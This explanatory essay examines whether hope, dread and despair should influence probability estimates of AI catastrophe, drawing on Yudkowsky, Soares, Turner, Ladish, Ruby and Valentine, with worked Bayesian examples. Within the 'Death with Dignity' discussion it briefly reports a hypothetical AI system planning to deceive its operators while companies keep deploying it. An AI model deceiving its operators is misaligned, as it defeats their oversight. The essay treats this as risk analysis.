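# Keeping hope and despair out of probability estimates of AI catastrophe

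## What it means to keep mood out of a probability estimate

People who worry that artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction, or to something about as bad, often estimate how likely that is, and they sometimes have very strong feelings about it. Some writers on AI risk, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, hold that these feelings should not change the estimate, though the estimate may change how a person feels. Critics doubt that minds work this way, or object to the attitude that came with the advice.

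*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) shows why someone would need such advice. Tobes describes waking most mornings in February 2023 with a vague sense of doom, going to the window of an East London flat and picturing swarms of killer drones over the rooftops. Tobes did not know where the feeling came from. AI was one possible cause, as OpenAI was moving fast and Tobes had been reading post after post about the odds of catastrophe. Tobes also already thought it would be hard to give a powerful system the goals its makers intended. But it was cold and dark, Tobes was prone to anxiety, and the project that paid the bills had no future funding yet.

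A month later Tobes sat down with a friend to work out the actual risk. Tobes wavered between two thoughts. The first was that no new technology has ever killed off humanity, so a good forecaster should start with a very low estimate and demand a lot of evidence before changing it. The second was that intelligence is the main tool for gaining power, and more powerful strangers have suddenly devastated many indigenous peoples. When the friend asked for a number, Tobes said, "So maybe like 20%?"

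How much of that 20% came from the arguments, and how much from the winter?

### Credences, moods and what "doom" refers to

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. P(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term "P(doom)" began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4.

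Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) cites the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks any estimate is a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". At an event that Tobes ran in June 2023, guests stuck notes on a wall chart to show their views. The largest cluster was around a 25% chance of catastrophe in about 20 years, and the next largest was around 75% in about seven.

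Some of this spread arises because people define "doom" differently. As Scribner points out, some mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, uses the narrow meaning. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make a distinction that many speakers skip. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. They call it existential if recovery is impossible because everyone is dead, or because AI has permanently disempowered humanity or propped up a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Someone who gives 5% to extinction and 30% to permanent loss of control might report either number as "my p(doom)".

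Restatements of an estimate can also get its deadline wrong. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk restated this as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years too early. Before attributing a high estimate to gloom or a low one to wishful thinking, it helps to check what outcome and period the estimate covers.

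A stated probability of AI catastrophe may not even be a credence. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, gives 10 to 20%, but he told CNN, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research. In a Guardian interview relayed by 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton answered that the figure was never a prediction. He meant it to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. The two men therefore disagree less about the basis for the figure than they seem to. But a figure chosen to convey seriousness is partly a message, and a bad month can affect a gut figure because there is no calculation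 to check it against.

Normally, if gloomy people were overestimating, you could tell from their record. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so if they give 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty should occur. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains why this check fails for forecasts of extinction from AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. But nobody will be around to score a correct forecast of extinction. Survival up to the deadline is also weak evidence, since it favors a person who said 10% over a person who said 20% by a ratio of only nine to eight. Tetlock now works with forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which people can at least count, but getting from those to extinction takes a further argument.

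The remaining option is to catch the distortion while the estimate is forming, by looking for mood and motivated reasoning. A mood is a lasting emotional state, such as hope, dread or despair, that may have causes unrelated to the question. Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true or wants the benefits of believing it. Either can occur without the other. The February darkness gave Tobes no reason to want the world to end, but it may have made that outcome seem more likely. A cheerful person can still have a motive to give a high estimate because, as Harford notes, forecasts win people attention and boost reputations, sometimes even when they turn out wrong.

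### Which way the influence should run

The norm is older than the current worry about AI. Yudkowsky (2007) set it out in *Feeling Rational*, a short essay that first appeared on April 26, 2007, according to badger (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Feeling Rational*. He was arguing against the popular idea that rational people are cold. He could find no theorem of probability theory that requires anyone to be "ice-cold and expressionless", and he defended strong feeling as long as it rests on sound belief.

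Suppose you believe that a goblin in your closet ties your shoelaces together. This is a belief about the world, so it can be proven wrong. You are angry at the goblin because you believe in it, so if the belief is foolish, the anger is foolish too. If you were very calm and the goblin didn't bother you, you would still expect to open the closet and find the laces tied. Your emotions don't affect what happens in the closet, so neither anger nor calm should change your best guess.

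Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who is happy when he dreams that his dead brother has turned up alive, and sad when he wakes. Both feelings followed from what the man believed at the time, but only the sadness was based on a true belief.

Evidence may change a probability estimate, and the estimate may change how a person feels, but a feeling should not change the estimate unless the feeling itself provides evidence.

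A mood should change a probability estimate only if it is evidence about the claim. The strength of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, one multiplies the odds by that ratio. Tobes's estimate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. If the dread came from darkness and money trouble, it would have been just as likely in a world where AI turns out fine, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. If Tobes had instead picked up on something real without being able to put it into words, the dread might be twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe, to use an invented figure. Tobes would then be justified in moving to odds of 1 to 2, or about 33%.

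It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Tobes reads some alarming news, raises the estimate to 33%, and feels dread. Tobes then treats the dread as a further reason to worry and moves to 50%. Each step feels like taking the evidence seriously, but the evidence justified only 33%.

The summary that badger quotes adds another exception by restricting the norm to "events that do not depend causally on your emotions". Your mood doesn't affect whether a closet contains shoelaces, but a researcher's discouragement can affect whether they finish a project, so a forecast about the project should take the discouragement into account. One person's mood has very little effect on whether humanity survives, so the exception hardly matters for a single person's p(doom). It matters more if despair spreads through the small group of people working on the problem.

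Hope can lower an estimate of catastrophe just as dread can raise it, so keeping mood out of the estimate doesn't mean cheering up or calming down. Yudkowsky borrows the image of an iron approaching your face. If you think the iron is hot when it is cool, your fear is mistaken, and so is your calm if you think it is cool when it is hot. Calm is an emotional state too, and shouldn't be treated as the default. Errors that feel comfortable are probably harder to notice, because people rarely question why they feel fine. Tobes describes hearing a government economist explain, in a Westminster pub in late January 2020, that everyone was overreacting to a virus in China. Tobes had a half-formed thought that even a small chance of a big pandemic might justify a strong reaction, but didn't voice it and felt a little reassured by the economist's confidence.

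### Three claims that need different support

The norm of keeping mood out of a probability estimate contains at least three claims, and someone can accept any of them without the others. Arguments about the norm tend to go wrong because people treat it as a single claim.

As a matter of logic, wanting or fearing an outcome is not evidence that it will happen. With the two exceptions above, this is very hard to dispute, and no experiment could refute it. One commenter on *Feeling Rational* tried to refute it with neuroscience, arguing that studies of brain lesions show people cannot form judgments at all without emotional responses. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was deriving a standard for judging beliefs, not describing the order in which the brain does things. That seems right, but it means the standard could be correct even if nobody can meet it.

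Whether people can keep mood out of their estimates in practice is an empirical question, and the essay says only that thinking so clearly "may take some effort". Another commenter agreed that strong emotions can be appropriate, but expected stronger emotions to bring more bias. The commenter wanted better cues for telling more biased feelings from less biased ones, and people were still looking for such cues fifteen years later.

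Tobes describes a machine learning PhD student who, in spring 2021, was miserable and convinced that AI would kill him. His labmates thought this was science fiction, and Tobes privately wondered if the real trouble was lockdown loneliness. A year later the student had quit the PhD and felt much better, and he still thought AI would probably kill him. If loneliness alone had caused his belief, the belief should have faded with it. But this is one man, seen at two parties and recalled by a writer who admits to a so-so memory. The student may also have formed the belief while he was miserable and never re-examined it.

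Another claim is that people may choose their attitude to the estimate once they have made it. This is a claim about how to live, and *Feeling Rational* does not really support it. In that essay, feelings follow from beliefs. If grief is the fitting response to a true and terrible belief, it isn't obvious how much is left to choose. A later reply, *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, accepts that rationality does not require coldness but disputes that a feeling has the same standing as the belief beneath it. A commenter on the original essay had similarly argued that the sensible question about anger is whether it helps or hurts you. On this view, a person can keep the belief and still decide that despair is not worth having.

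Some people do seem to keep their mood out of their estimates. At a party in the summer of 2022, Tobes talked to a researcher whose plan was to have a small, fully understood AI check a vastly more powerful one. The researcher compared this to building Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. "We're not super hopeful, but we're trying," he said cheerfully. Nobody at his organization put more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need one. This suggests they meant what they said, since people who were only talking gloomily would have taken the government's pension incentives.

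### April 2022

For years this was mostly a point about good reasoning in general. It became pressing in April 2022, when, within two weeks, Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an extremely pessimistic post about humanity's chances of surviving AI as capable as people, and several laboratories released strikingly good results. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, a post from that month on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes how people then called for pulling "fire alarms", others decided to change careers, and the forum filled up with posts about AI.

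The guide advises readers to work out from arguments and evidence what they themselves expect to happen before they react to it. Panic might turn out to be the right response, but only after that step. How to live with the answer is a separate question for each person to settle, though the guide cautions that any way of coping should keep them in touch with reality even when that is uncomfortable. It also warns that a situation that feels dire can come to feel urgent, when even the people with the shortest timelines were expecting it to take years.

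The comments show how hard this was. One reader wrote that Yudkowsky's post had revived their fears from 2018 without revealing any danger they hadn't already known about. Under the norm, that reader could become more afraid without raising their p(doom). Another thought the typical view on LessWrong had gone from "pretty worried" to a chance of disaster above 40%, and blamed most of the shift on Yudkowsky's influence over the community plus some "internet cabin fever". That may be too harsh, since the new AI results were evidence, and anyone who had not expected them should have changed their estimate.

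A third commenter, a layperson who had followed the subject for years, was in a worse position. Many people on the forum seemed to be telling this reader to expect to die, and the reader couldn't judge the technical arguments. Someone like that has to rely mostly on other people's alarm as evidence. The alarm is good evidence if people reached it by studying the problem but very weak evidence if they picked it up from one another, and an outsider can't easily tell which happened.

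## The case for separation: Yudkowsky and Soares

Much of "Death with Dignity", which Yudkowsky posted on April 1, 2022, is advice on how to stay honest with yourself about the odds while you keep working on a problem you don't expect to solve.

Yudkowsky starts with the forecast that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. His own institute had tried and failed. He gave other researchers little chance, including Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought Olah's methods would at best let someone at an AI company warn that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know. The managers would carry on anyway, because the warning wasn't certain and competitors were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic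 both backed off, he expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Anyone who believes this will find it hard to stay motivated. As Yudkowsky puts it, doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". One way out is to raise the estimate until the work feels worthwhile again, which the norm forbids. Another is to become a person who doesn't need decent odds, but few people can do that at will. Yudkowsky suggests that people who can't expect to save humanity change their goal to helping it die with a little more dignity. He measures dignity by how far an effort raises humanity's log odds of survival, so by that measure a project can succeed even if everyone dies.

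Yudkowsky explicitly rejects giving up, because it wouldn't improve the log odds of survival. But the word "dignity" suggests resignation, and Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, called the framing demotivating. Yudkowsky does admit to trying a little less hard than before. He had fought hardest when survival looked to be around 50%, and had partly burned himself out.

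### Which parts were a joke

The post's full title was "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", after Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks if it is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" Many readers couldn't tell how much of the post he meant.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague at the institute, explained in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed that only the title and that late answer were jokes. The title was a joke because neither believing that p(doom) is high nor framing it to yourself in a certain way is a strategy. The late answer was a joke because in it Yudkowsky pretended that the rest of the post was one. The rest gave his honest view, along with a mindset he found motivating and thought would protect people from self-deception.

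The "0%" was not literal either. Bensinger took it to mean a chance too low to pin down, and low enough that a lot of progress could still leave it below 10%. He would have been shocked if Yudkowsky had meant one in a billion. Yudkowsky never gives a number in the post, which is strange given that he urges people to be honest about the odds.

His view was not the institute's official position. The year before, Bensinger had surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). Five of them worked at the institute. They put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people are too few to show what the whole staff thought, but even these five disagreed a lot. The lowest estimate implies a 34% chance of avoiding that catastrophe, 17 times the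 2% implied by the highest.

The joke answer also fits poorly with the rest of the post. Yudkowsky argues against telling people that everything is fine, because if good people lie, nobody can treat what they say as evidence. Yet he deliberately leaves frightened readers a way to dismiss the post, and says that some of them will be happier and more productive if they do. Those readers would be choosing a lower estimate because it felt better. Yudkowsky hints at this when the imaginary reader asks how to decide which world to live in, and he replies that you do it by figuring out what is true.

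### Why not just assume the plan will work?

Suppose a researcher has a scheme for making AI safe, and there are strong arguments that it can't work. The researcher reasons that if those arguments are right, everyone dies whatever anyone does, so it makes sense to act as if the arguments are wrong. This isn't obviously wishful thinking, because if a choice only matters in some possible worlds, those are the worlds to consider when making it.

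Yudkowsky's best reply is that people don't stop at one such assumption. The researcher might assume that AI progress will be slow, that the leading companies will cooperate, and that a favorite technique will still work on much more powerful systems. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true and the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The researcher is then planning for a very unlikely world, even though each assumption felt reasonable.

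Real assumptions are rarely independent. Slow progress might make cooperation easier, which would raise the joint probability, though never above 20%. But you can only make that correction if you know what you have assumed, and Yudkowsky says people who reason this way usually aren't keeping count of their assumptions. He adds that the argument, if valid, would justify exactly one improbable assumption in your life.

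He also thinks such people, having bet everything on one particular stroke of luck, will be badly placed if a different one turns up. If humanity survives, he thinks it will probably be because of a surprise nobody had planned around, and the people able to use it will be those who kept an accurate picture of the situation and had skills and resources ready.

Another of Yudkowsky's replies is much weaker. He claims that in an untested and difficult field, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has a 0% chance. Plans do tend to go worse than expected, and he compares AI to rocket prototypes, but he gives no track record to justify such a large reduction. Someone who lowers every hopeful estimate to zero will probably feel more realistic than someone who raises them all, but will be just as badly calibrated.

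### Counting survival in bits

The odds of survival are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, adding one bit to the log odds doubles the odds.

If survival has a 1% chance, the odds are 1 to 99. A project that adds one bit doubles the odds to 2 to 99, or about 2%. If the chance is 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and a project that adds one bit raises them to 2 to 1, or about 67%. Both projects count as the same amount of dignity, but the first adds about one percentage point to humanity's chances and the second adds nearly 17.

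This scale is appealing because it makes small gains near zero visible. Getting from 1% to 50% takes fewer than seven doublings of the odds, so a person who contributes one doubling has done a noticeable part of the job. Yudkowsky accepts that enough doublings would add up to survival, but tells readers not to set their hearts on it.

But people who care about survival should want the 17 points much more than the one point. A commenter on the post showed that maximizing log odds can even lead to the wrong choice. In the example, a gamble leaves humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, each equally likely. The overall chance of survival is 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. However, the gamble's average log odds equal those of a flat chance of about 0.32%, so someone maximizing log odds would reject it.

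The commenter pointed out that this could also discourage people from learning the truth, which is a flaw in a measure meant to help them face reality. Suppose your estimate is 0.55%, and you could find out whether the real figure is 0.1% or 1%. Finding out wouldn't change humanity's chances, but it would lower your expected score by about 0.8 bits.

A reply in the same thread compares counting bits to careful gambling. A gambler who expects to make many more bets should try to win a fraction of their bankroll at a time rather than stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling it, because losing would end the game. Likewise, if humanity's chances are tiny and will only improve through many small steps, it makes sense to look for steps that multiply the odds. According to the reply, this holds only while more such steps are coming, no single large gain is available, and the chance is still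 far from the point of diminishing returns. The original commenter wasn't fully satisfied, because anyone who expects their estimate to rise should raise it now.

The gambling defense seems good enough for a motivational device but not for choosing between projects. Another commenter made a similar distinction, suggesting that people pursue bits from day to day but judge long-run plans by the plain probability of survival. Yudkowsky's own history also fits this, since he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was near 50%, where each bit raised it the most.

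Plain probability also brings back a sensible form of the argument about convenient assumptions. Suppose you are 90% sure that humanity's chance is 1%, but give 10% to the possibility that it is really 50%. A project worth one bit in either case then adds about 2.5 percentage points on average, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the 50% case. This is a good reason to care about how the project does in the hopeful case, but not to raise that case's probability above 10% or to live as though it were true.

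### Facing a bad world without feeling grim all day

Soares (2015), writing as So8res, had addressed the emotional side years earlier in the series *Replacing Guilt*. He began it for people who motivate themselves with guilt and shame, such as those who binge-watch television and then use the guilt to force themselves to work the next day. The series aims to replace guilt and shame with motivation that comes from caring about something. Its examples include poverty, failed job interviews and earthquakes. Soares wasn't writing about AI forecasts, but other people later applied the series to p(doom).

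Soares's essay "See the dark world" describes a habit he calls "tolerification", in which people who notice something bad reach for an explanation that makes it bearable. Someone who fails an interview may decide that the questions were stupid. Someone who learns that a few thousand dollars can save a life may declare that lives have no price, or conclude cynically that lives aren't worth much. Soares wants people to admit both that a life is enormously valuable and that saving one costs about $3,000, however uncomfortable that is.

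His remedy is to ask "what if?" The failed candidate can ask what they would do if they lacked the skill, without first accepting that they do. Perhaps they would practice more, or apply to many more places. Once they have a plan for the bad case, admitting that they are in it becomes less threatening. The same exercise works for someone who can't bear to consider a high p(doom), because they can work out how they would live at 80% before deciding whether 80% is right.

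Soares counts cynicism as a form of tolerification. A person who decides that everything is hopeless no longer has to do anything hard. That can be a relief, so wishful thinking can push p(doom) up as well as down.

"Detach the grim-o-meter" is about how to handle your mood after looking at the state of the world. Soares imagines an inner gauge, with perhaps seven to twelve settings, that makes people feel as grim as they think the world is. If the gauge tracks the whole world, it will either stick at the maximum permanently or jump around with distant events that have nothing to do with their day. He thinks it should track local conditions instead, so that people get grimmer when the task in front of them gets harder and relax when they have a chance to recover. In his view, someone can look squarely at terrible things, feel determined to change them, and then go on a pleasant picnic.

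Soares gives a reason, missing from *Feeling Rational*, not to feel terrible about a terrible belief. He asks what a feeling is useful for, and finds that being miserable in proportion to the world's problems is useful for very little. His argument is about usefulness, but his advice should also make estimates more accurate. You have less reason to resist evidence for raising your p(doom) from 20% to 40% if the higher number doesn't have to make your life worse.

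The same arc of the series, "The dark world", includes an essay called "Being unable to despair". Despair is also hard to reconcile with Soares's advice to look at the available actions and take whichever seems most likely to lead to a good future. One action can be better than another even if neither is likely to succeed.

Bensinger brought up the grim-o-meter in the argument over "Death with Dignity". He contrasted it with the opposite advice, to feel the emotions that match reality, and thought either could help some people and either could go too far. He didn't recommend the dignity framing to everyone, because he expected people's minds to work very differently from one another. That seems right to me about motivation, but it doesn't change the rule about evidence.

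### A plan that feels like a prediction

By December 2025, people were regularly asking Yudkowsky how he coped with the end of the world. He gives three answers in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. He finds the character who goes mad as doom approaches a boring cliché and declines to play that role. He also doesn't make the end of the world a story about himself, and he simply decides to stay sane.

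Yudkowsky denies that this last answer is the sort of self-deception he has always opposed, although deciding to stay sane by expecting to stay sane sounds like believing something because it helps. His explanation depends on what he calls the epistemic-instrumental firewall, meaning "factual questions absolutely separated from the consequences of believing things".

He gives the example of getting out of bed. On rare occasions, he gets up by picturing himself rising in a few seconds and letting that picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan because he uses it to control what his body does, not to describe what will probably happen.

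Someone who has gotten up at the first alarm on three of the last ten mornings might tell himself that he is 95% certain to get up today, hoping that believing it makes it true. Yudkowsky would instead picture getting up and leave the forecast at about 30%. If picturing it worked most mornings, he could then raise the forecast, because he would have a record to support it. He can take the plan into account when forecasting, but he must not inflate the forecast to make the plan work.

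People who inflate their estimated chance of success sometimes call the method "hyperstition", making something true by believing it. Yudkowsky is scathing about this, but he concedes that it can work. For example, someone who expects it to get them out of bed may well get up. He objects that they could have had the same benefit without corrupting their beliefs. This position is stronger than claiming that self-deception never helps, but it depends on people being able to tell a plan from a belief when the two feel alike.

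Yudkowsky expects almost nobody to recognize the mental process he describes, and warns readers who don't recognize it to stop looking. So the essay shows at most that one man believes he can keep hope and despair out of his estimates. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write it, replied that hearing "have you considered just not doing that?" had helped him be less melodramatic. That is encouraging, but being less melodramatic doesn't necessarily lead to better forecasts. Another commenter worried that people could protect their calm by treating unwelcome information with contempt, which would feel like sanity to them but break the norm as badly as panic does.

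### Making room for dread

The writer Ruby gave brief advice in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, but came to think it wasn't a full answer to expecting to lose everyone you love within a decade or two. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) compares the feeling to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone is expected to die. Ruby had also recently become a parent and did not know if the child would live to be a teenager.

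Ruby keeps a strict form of the norm. He allows people to change a painful feeling by making their beliefs more accurate or by improving the world, but not by believing something false or by turning their attention away so that they deal with the problem less well. Clinging to "there's still a chance" counts as a distortion if it stops them from planning for what they expect.

A lot of pain remains, and Ruby advises letting it be there. The approach borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for unpleasant feelings. Ruby specifies that this means accepting the feeling, not the situation. Nearly all emotions are tolerable, several can exist at once, and fighting them makes them worse. Ruby still enjoys good meals and time with the child, though sometimes a bit less because of the doom, and finds that the dread is more likely to fade into the background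 when left alone.

Yudkowsky mostly warns about hope, but Ruby also names pressures that push p(doom) up. People often prefer a definite bad outcome to an uncertain one that is less bad, so concluding that everyone will die can be easier than living with "probably". High estimates also protect against disappointment. Ruby reports feeling the pull towards certainty, and resists it by remembering that nobody has built superintelligence before and that humanity has perhaps a 3% or 5% chance of getting lucky.

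Depression is the most worrying of these pressures. Ruby thinks predicting doom can make people depressed, and that depression then makes all their predictions gloomier. This cycle could repeat several times without the person learning anything new about AI. Ruby bases this on personal impression, though psychologists have run experiments on depression and judgment. Yudkowsky grants that clearer thinking may not fix a shortage of a neurotransmitter, and says medication might.

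Soares and Ruby both want people to look directly at how bad things are and still have pleasant afternoons. But Soares sees no reason for your mood to track the fate of the world, whereas Ruby thinks feeling awful about doom is appropriate and would rather look at it too much than too little. Both approaches could skew a probability estimate. Detaching your mood may stop you noticing when your dread is a response to something real, while letting the dread stay means you have to keep checking whether it has moved the number.

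## Critics of the norm and of the attitude that came with it

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to "Death with Dignity" in "Emotionally Confronting a Probably-Doomed World: Against Motivation Via Dignity Points" (2022). He takes it as given that humanity very probably won't solve alignment in time, and asks what people should do next. He thinks people lose heart because stories have taught them that without a happy ending they must be in a tragedy. But he knows of no theorem showing that an ideal agent with a bleak forecast must be glum.

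Turner wrote the first half for readers who might want to give up and, if ten years are left, spend them with family and friends and take whatever job they like. He thinks this would waste any lucky break, because nobody would still be working to take advantage of it. Most goals call for the same early steps, such as gathering resources and learning skills, so a good plan for a probably doomed world is much like a good plan for a hopeful one. He would train many new researchers even before anyone knows what they should work on, and would tell each of them that they probably won't save the world.

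In the second half, Turner objects to Yudkowsky's advice to aim for dignity. Suppose your mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault. You are not a burglar, so you probably won't get the door open before she dies. Turner thinks that if you followed Yudkowsky's advice, you would look for dignified plans, which might work if the installers installed the door badly, and you would try not to get your hopes up. Turner would instead look for plans that get his mother out, while remembering that he will probably fail. He thinks this search is also more likely to find the dignified plans.

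In theory, searching for the most dignified plan and searching for the plan most likely to bring survival should usually lead to the same plan, because Yudkowsky defines dignity by how much an effort raises the log odds of survival. But Turner worries about how people fool themselves. He quotes an older essay by Yudkowsky, which warns that someone who only wants to have tried their best can buy a lottery ticket with their last dollar and feel satisfied. A commenter on Ladish's reply to Yudkowsky made the opposite guess about human psychology. If every plan seems to leave a 0% chance of survival, people can't rank plans by that chance, but they may still sense that one is more dignified than another. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people judge dignity or the chance of survival more accurately, and neither side had evidence beyond introspection.

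Turner adds in a footnote that feelings are not beliefs, and that he thinks of some feelings as actions that are hard to control. If a feeling is partly an action, a person can ask what it is good for, as Soares does, and can feel strong without believing that the future will go well.

### Outs, defiance and denial

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish takes his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. The player should instead work out which draws could still win the game, known as "outs", and plan for one of them, knowing that it probably won't come. Ladish recommends the same strategy as Yudkowsky and changes only the mindset. He thinks people can keep hope as a motive while being honest about grim probabilities.

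Several commenters replied that card players know their outs, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. One of them pointed out that you might survive because the next few turns are less devastating than you expect. If that is one of your outs, a desperate plan built for the worst case is probably worse than ordinary good play. Whether to choose a desperate plan therefore depends partly on how reliable your high p(doom) is.

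AI_WAIFU, a commenter on "Death with Dignity", felt that adopting dignity as the goal was emotionally the same as giving up, whatever the odds, and expected to fight less hard for that goal. If humanity does survive, AI_WAIFU doesn't want to look back on having settled for dignity. The comment ends by resolving to think carefully, make a plan and get to work.

Bensinger liked both attitudes and expected different framings to suit different people. He thought defiance protects motivation but can make people lose sight of reality, while the dignity framing keeps them realistic but can sap their motivation. Another commenter described how defiance, which was supposed to leave probability estimates alone, might stop people from updating them. In the commenter's example, someone decides early in life to build a time machine because the payoff would be immense. The evidence gets worse every year,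 but the stakes feel too high to consider failure, so the person never switches to something achievable.

Ruby (2025), in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, has a similar worry about both Turner and Ladish. Turner's defiance feels to Ruby like denial, and he suggests that anyone drawn to it sit with their doom estimate for a while before fighting. He suspects that Ladish's approach, playing to your outs, leads more easily to fantasy plans. A Magic player might rely on a 10% draw followed by an independent 30% chance, for a 3% chance of winning overall. That can be correct in a card game, but Ruby doubts that anyone can plan an entire route to safe AI this way, and would value partial steps such as talking to governments.

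Ruby also doubts that the framings differ as much as their proponents think. If few people can stay motivated by a goal they expect to miss, those who play to their outs may be aiming to play them well, which is much the same as aiming for dignity. When Ruby's wife had cancer, which she survived, he did many things so that he would never look back and find something he could have tried but hadn't. He isn't sure whether that was Yudkowsky's attitude or Turner's.

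Ruby is more tolerant of a writer named Sarah, who moves between a "Fast World", in which AI will soon transform everything, and a "Slow World" with plenty of time. Sarah calls the Slow World a form of denial but recommends living there outside work, because she can bear the Fast World only for minutes or hours. Ruby thinks it is fine to put the dread aside for blocks of time, but not to try to avoid it altogether. Even putting it aside can make p(doom) estimates less reliable, because someone who expects catastrophe at work and an ordinary old age at home has two credences in the same claim and may report whichever one suits the conversation.

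### When the fear comes first

Turner, Ladish and AI_WAIFU don't try to change the estimate, but Valentine, who joined the rationalist community in 2011, questions how people arrived at it. In "Here's the exit" (2022), he suggests that some people use thoughts of AI doom as an alcoholic uses drink, to get away from a feeling that seems intolerable. He argues that if your body is in a state of emergency but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not seeing reality accurately. He recommends repeatedly and kindly returning your attention to what your body feels, until you can face the older pain underneath.

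Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, goes further into how this might work. His parents had lived through warnings of unbreathable air, population collapse and the Y2K computer bug, and his father thought people were projecting their fear of death onto the world. Valentine suspects that in some cases the cause is distress from infancy, before the child had any concept of a mother or of time. In his account, the adult can't perceive this pain as pain, so the world looks horrifying. When such people meet, they confirm each other's horror, but nobody soothes the original distress, so the horror has to get worse.

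Valentine says he isn't sure that any of this is happening, and he accepts that AI may be dangerous. But he claims that sound arguments for doom can't settle whether people are projecting their terror, because people who were projecting would also find those arguments and agree with one another about them. He compares this to someone having a panic attack in a burning building, where proving that the building is on fire doesn't prove that the person isn't panicking.

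Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that decisions driven by deep fear are often counterproductive and that paying attention to the body helps, but he objected to the all-or-nothing framing. He argued that people can do good work while gradually coming to terms with their emotions, and he expects that people partway through that process did almost all the important work in history. Valentine answered that he wasn't asking anyone to heal every trauma first, but he saw basically no point in working on AI risk without dissolving this particular one, or at least learning to notice it and stop it from taking over. Others replied that working through trauma can become an endless loop as easily as worrying about AI can.

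Many readers didn't recognize themselves in the description. One had no such inner experience and still believed AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another would much rather build new things than prevent disasters, and was disappointed that circumstances didn't allow it. A third said the description used to fit them, and that they still thought AI might kill everyone. This last report is the most interesting, because the belief outlasted the fear. But according to Valentine's theory, people can't see the pain from inside, so a denial fits the theory as well as an admission does. He concedes that the theory would be hard to disprove.

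One commenter proposed that researchers measure it by giving people who worry about AI a standard mood questionnaire, or tracking their heart rates, to see if they feel worse than others. Researchers could then see if people who take up exercise or meditation become less likely to believe in the risk. Valentine welcomed the idea, but noted that many other differences between the groups could confuse the results.

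### How much someone else's alarm is worth

Valentine contrasts a world heading for doom with a world of people projecting their terror, but another reply to him points out that both could be true, or neither. Terror makes the danger harder to judge but does not rule it out.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then learn that people who have studied the subject are alarmed. If their alarm is three times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, your odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If Valentine is right about them and they would have been alarmed either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and you stay at 10%.

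Discovering that the alarmed people were all frightened beforehand should bring someone's estimate back from 25% to 10%, because their alarm is then no longer evidence of risk. It shouldn't bring the estimate below 10%, because for that, alarm would have to be more common when the risk is low, and nothing in Valentine's theory implies this.

Most of the time you won't know who is frightened. Suppose careful people raise the alarm 60% of the time when the risk is high and 20% of the time when it is low, while frightened people always raise it. If you are equally likely to be listening to either kind, you will hear alarm 80% of the time when the risk is high and 60% when it is low. If you started with a 10% probability that the risk is high, hearing alarm raises it to only about 13%. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly a group's alarm loses its value as evidence once a large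 share of its members would raise it even if the risk were low.

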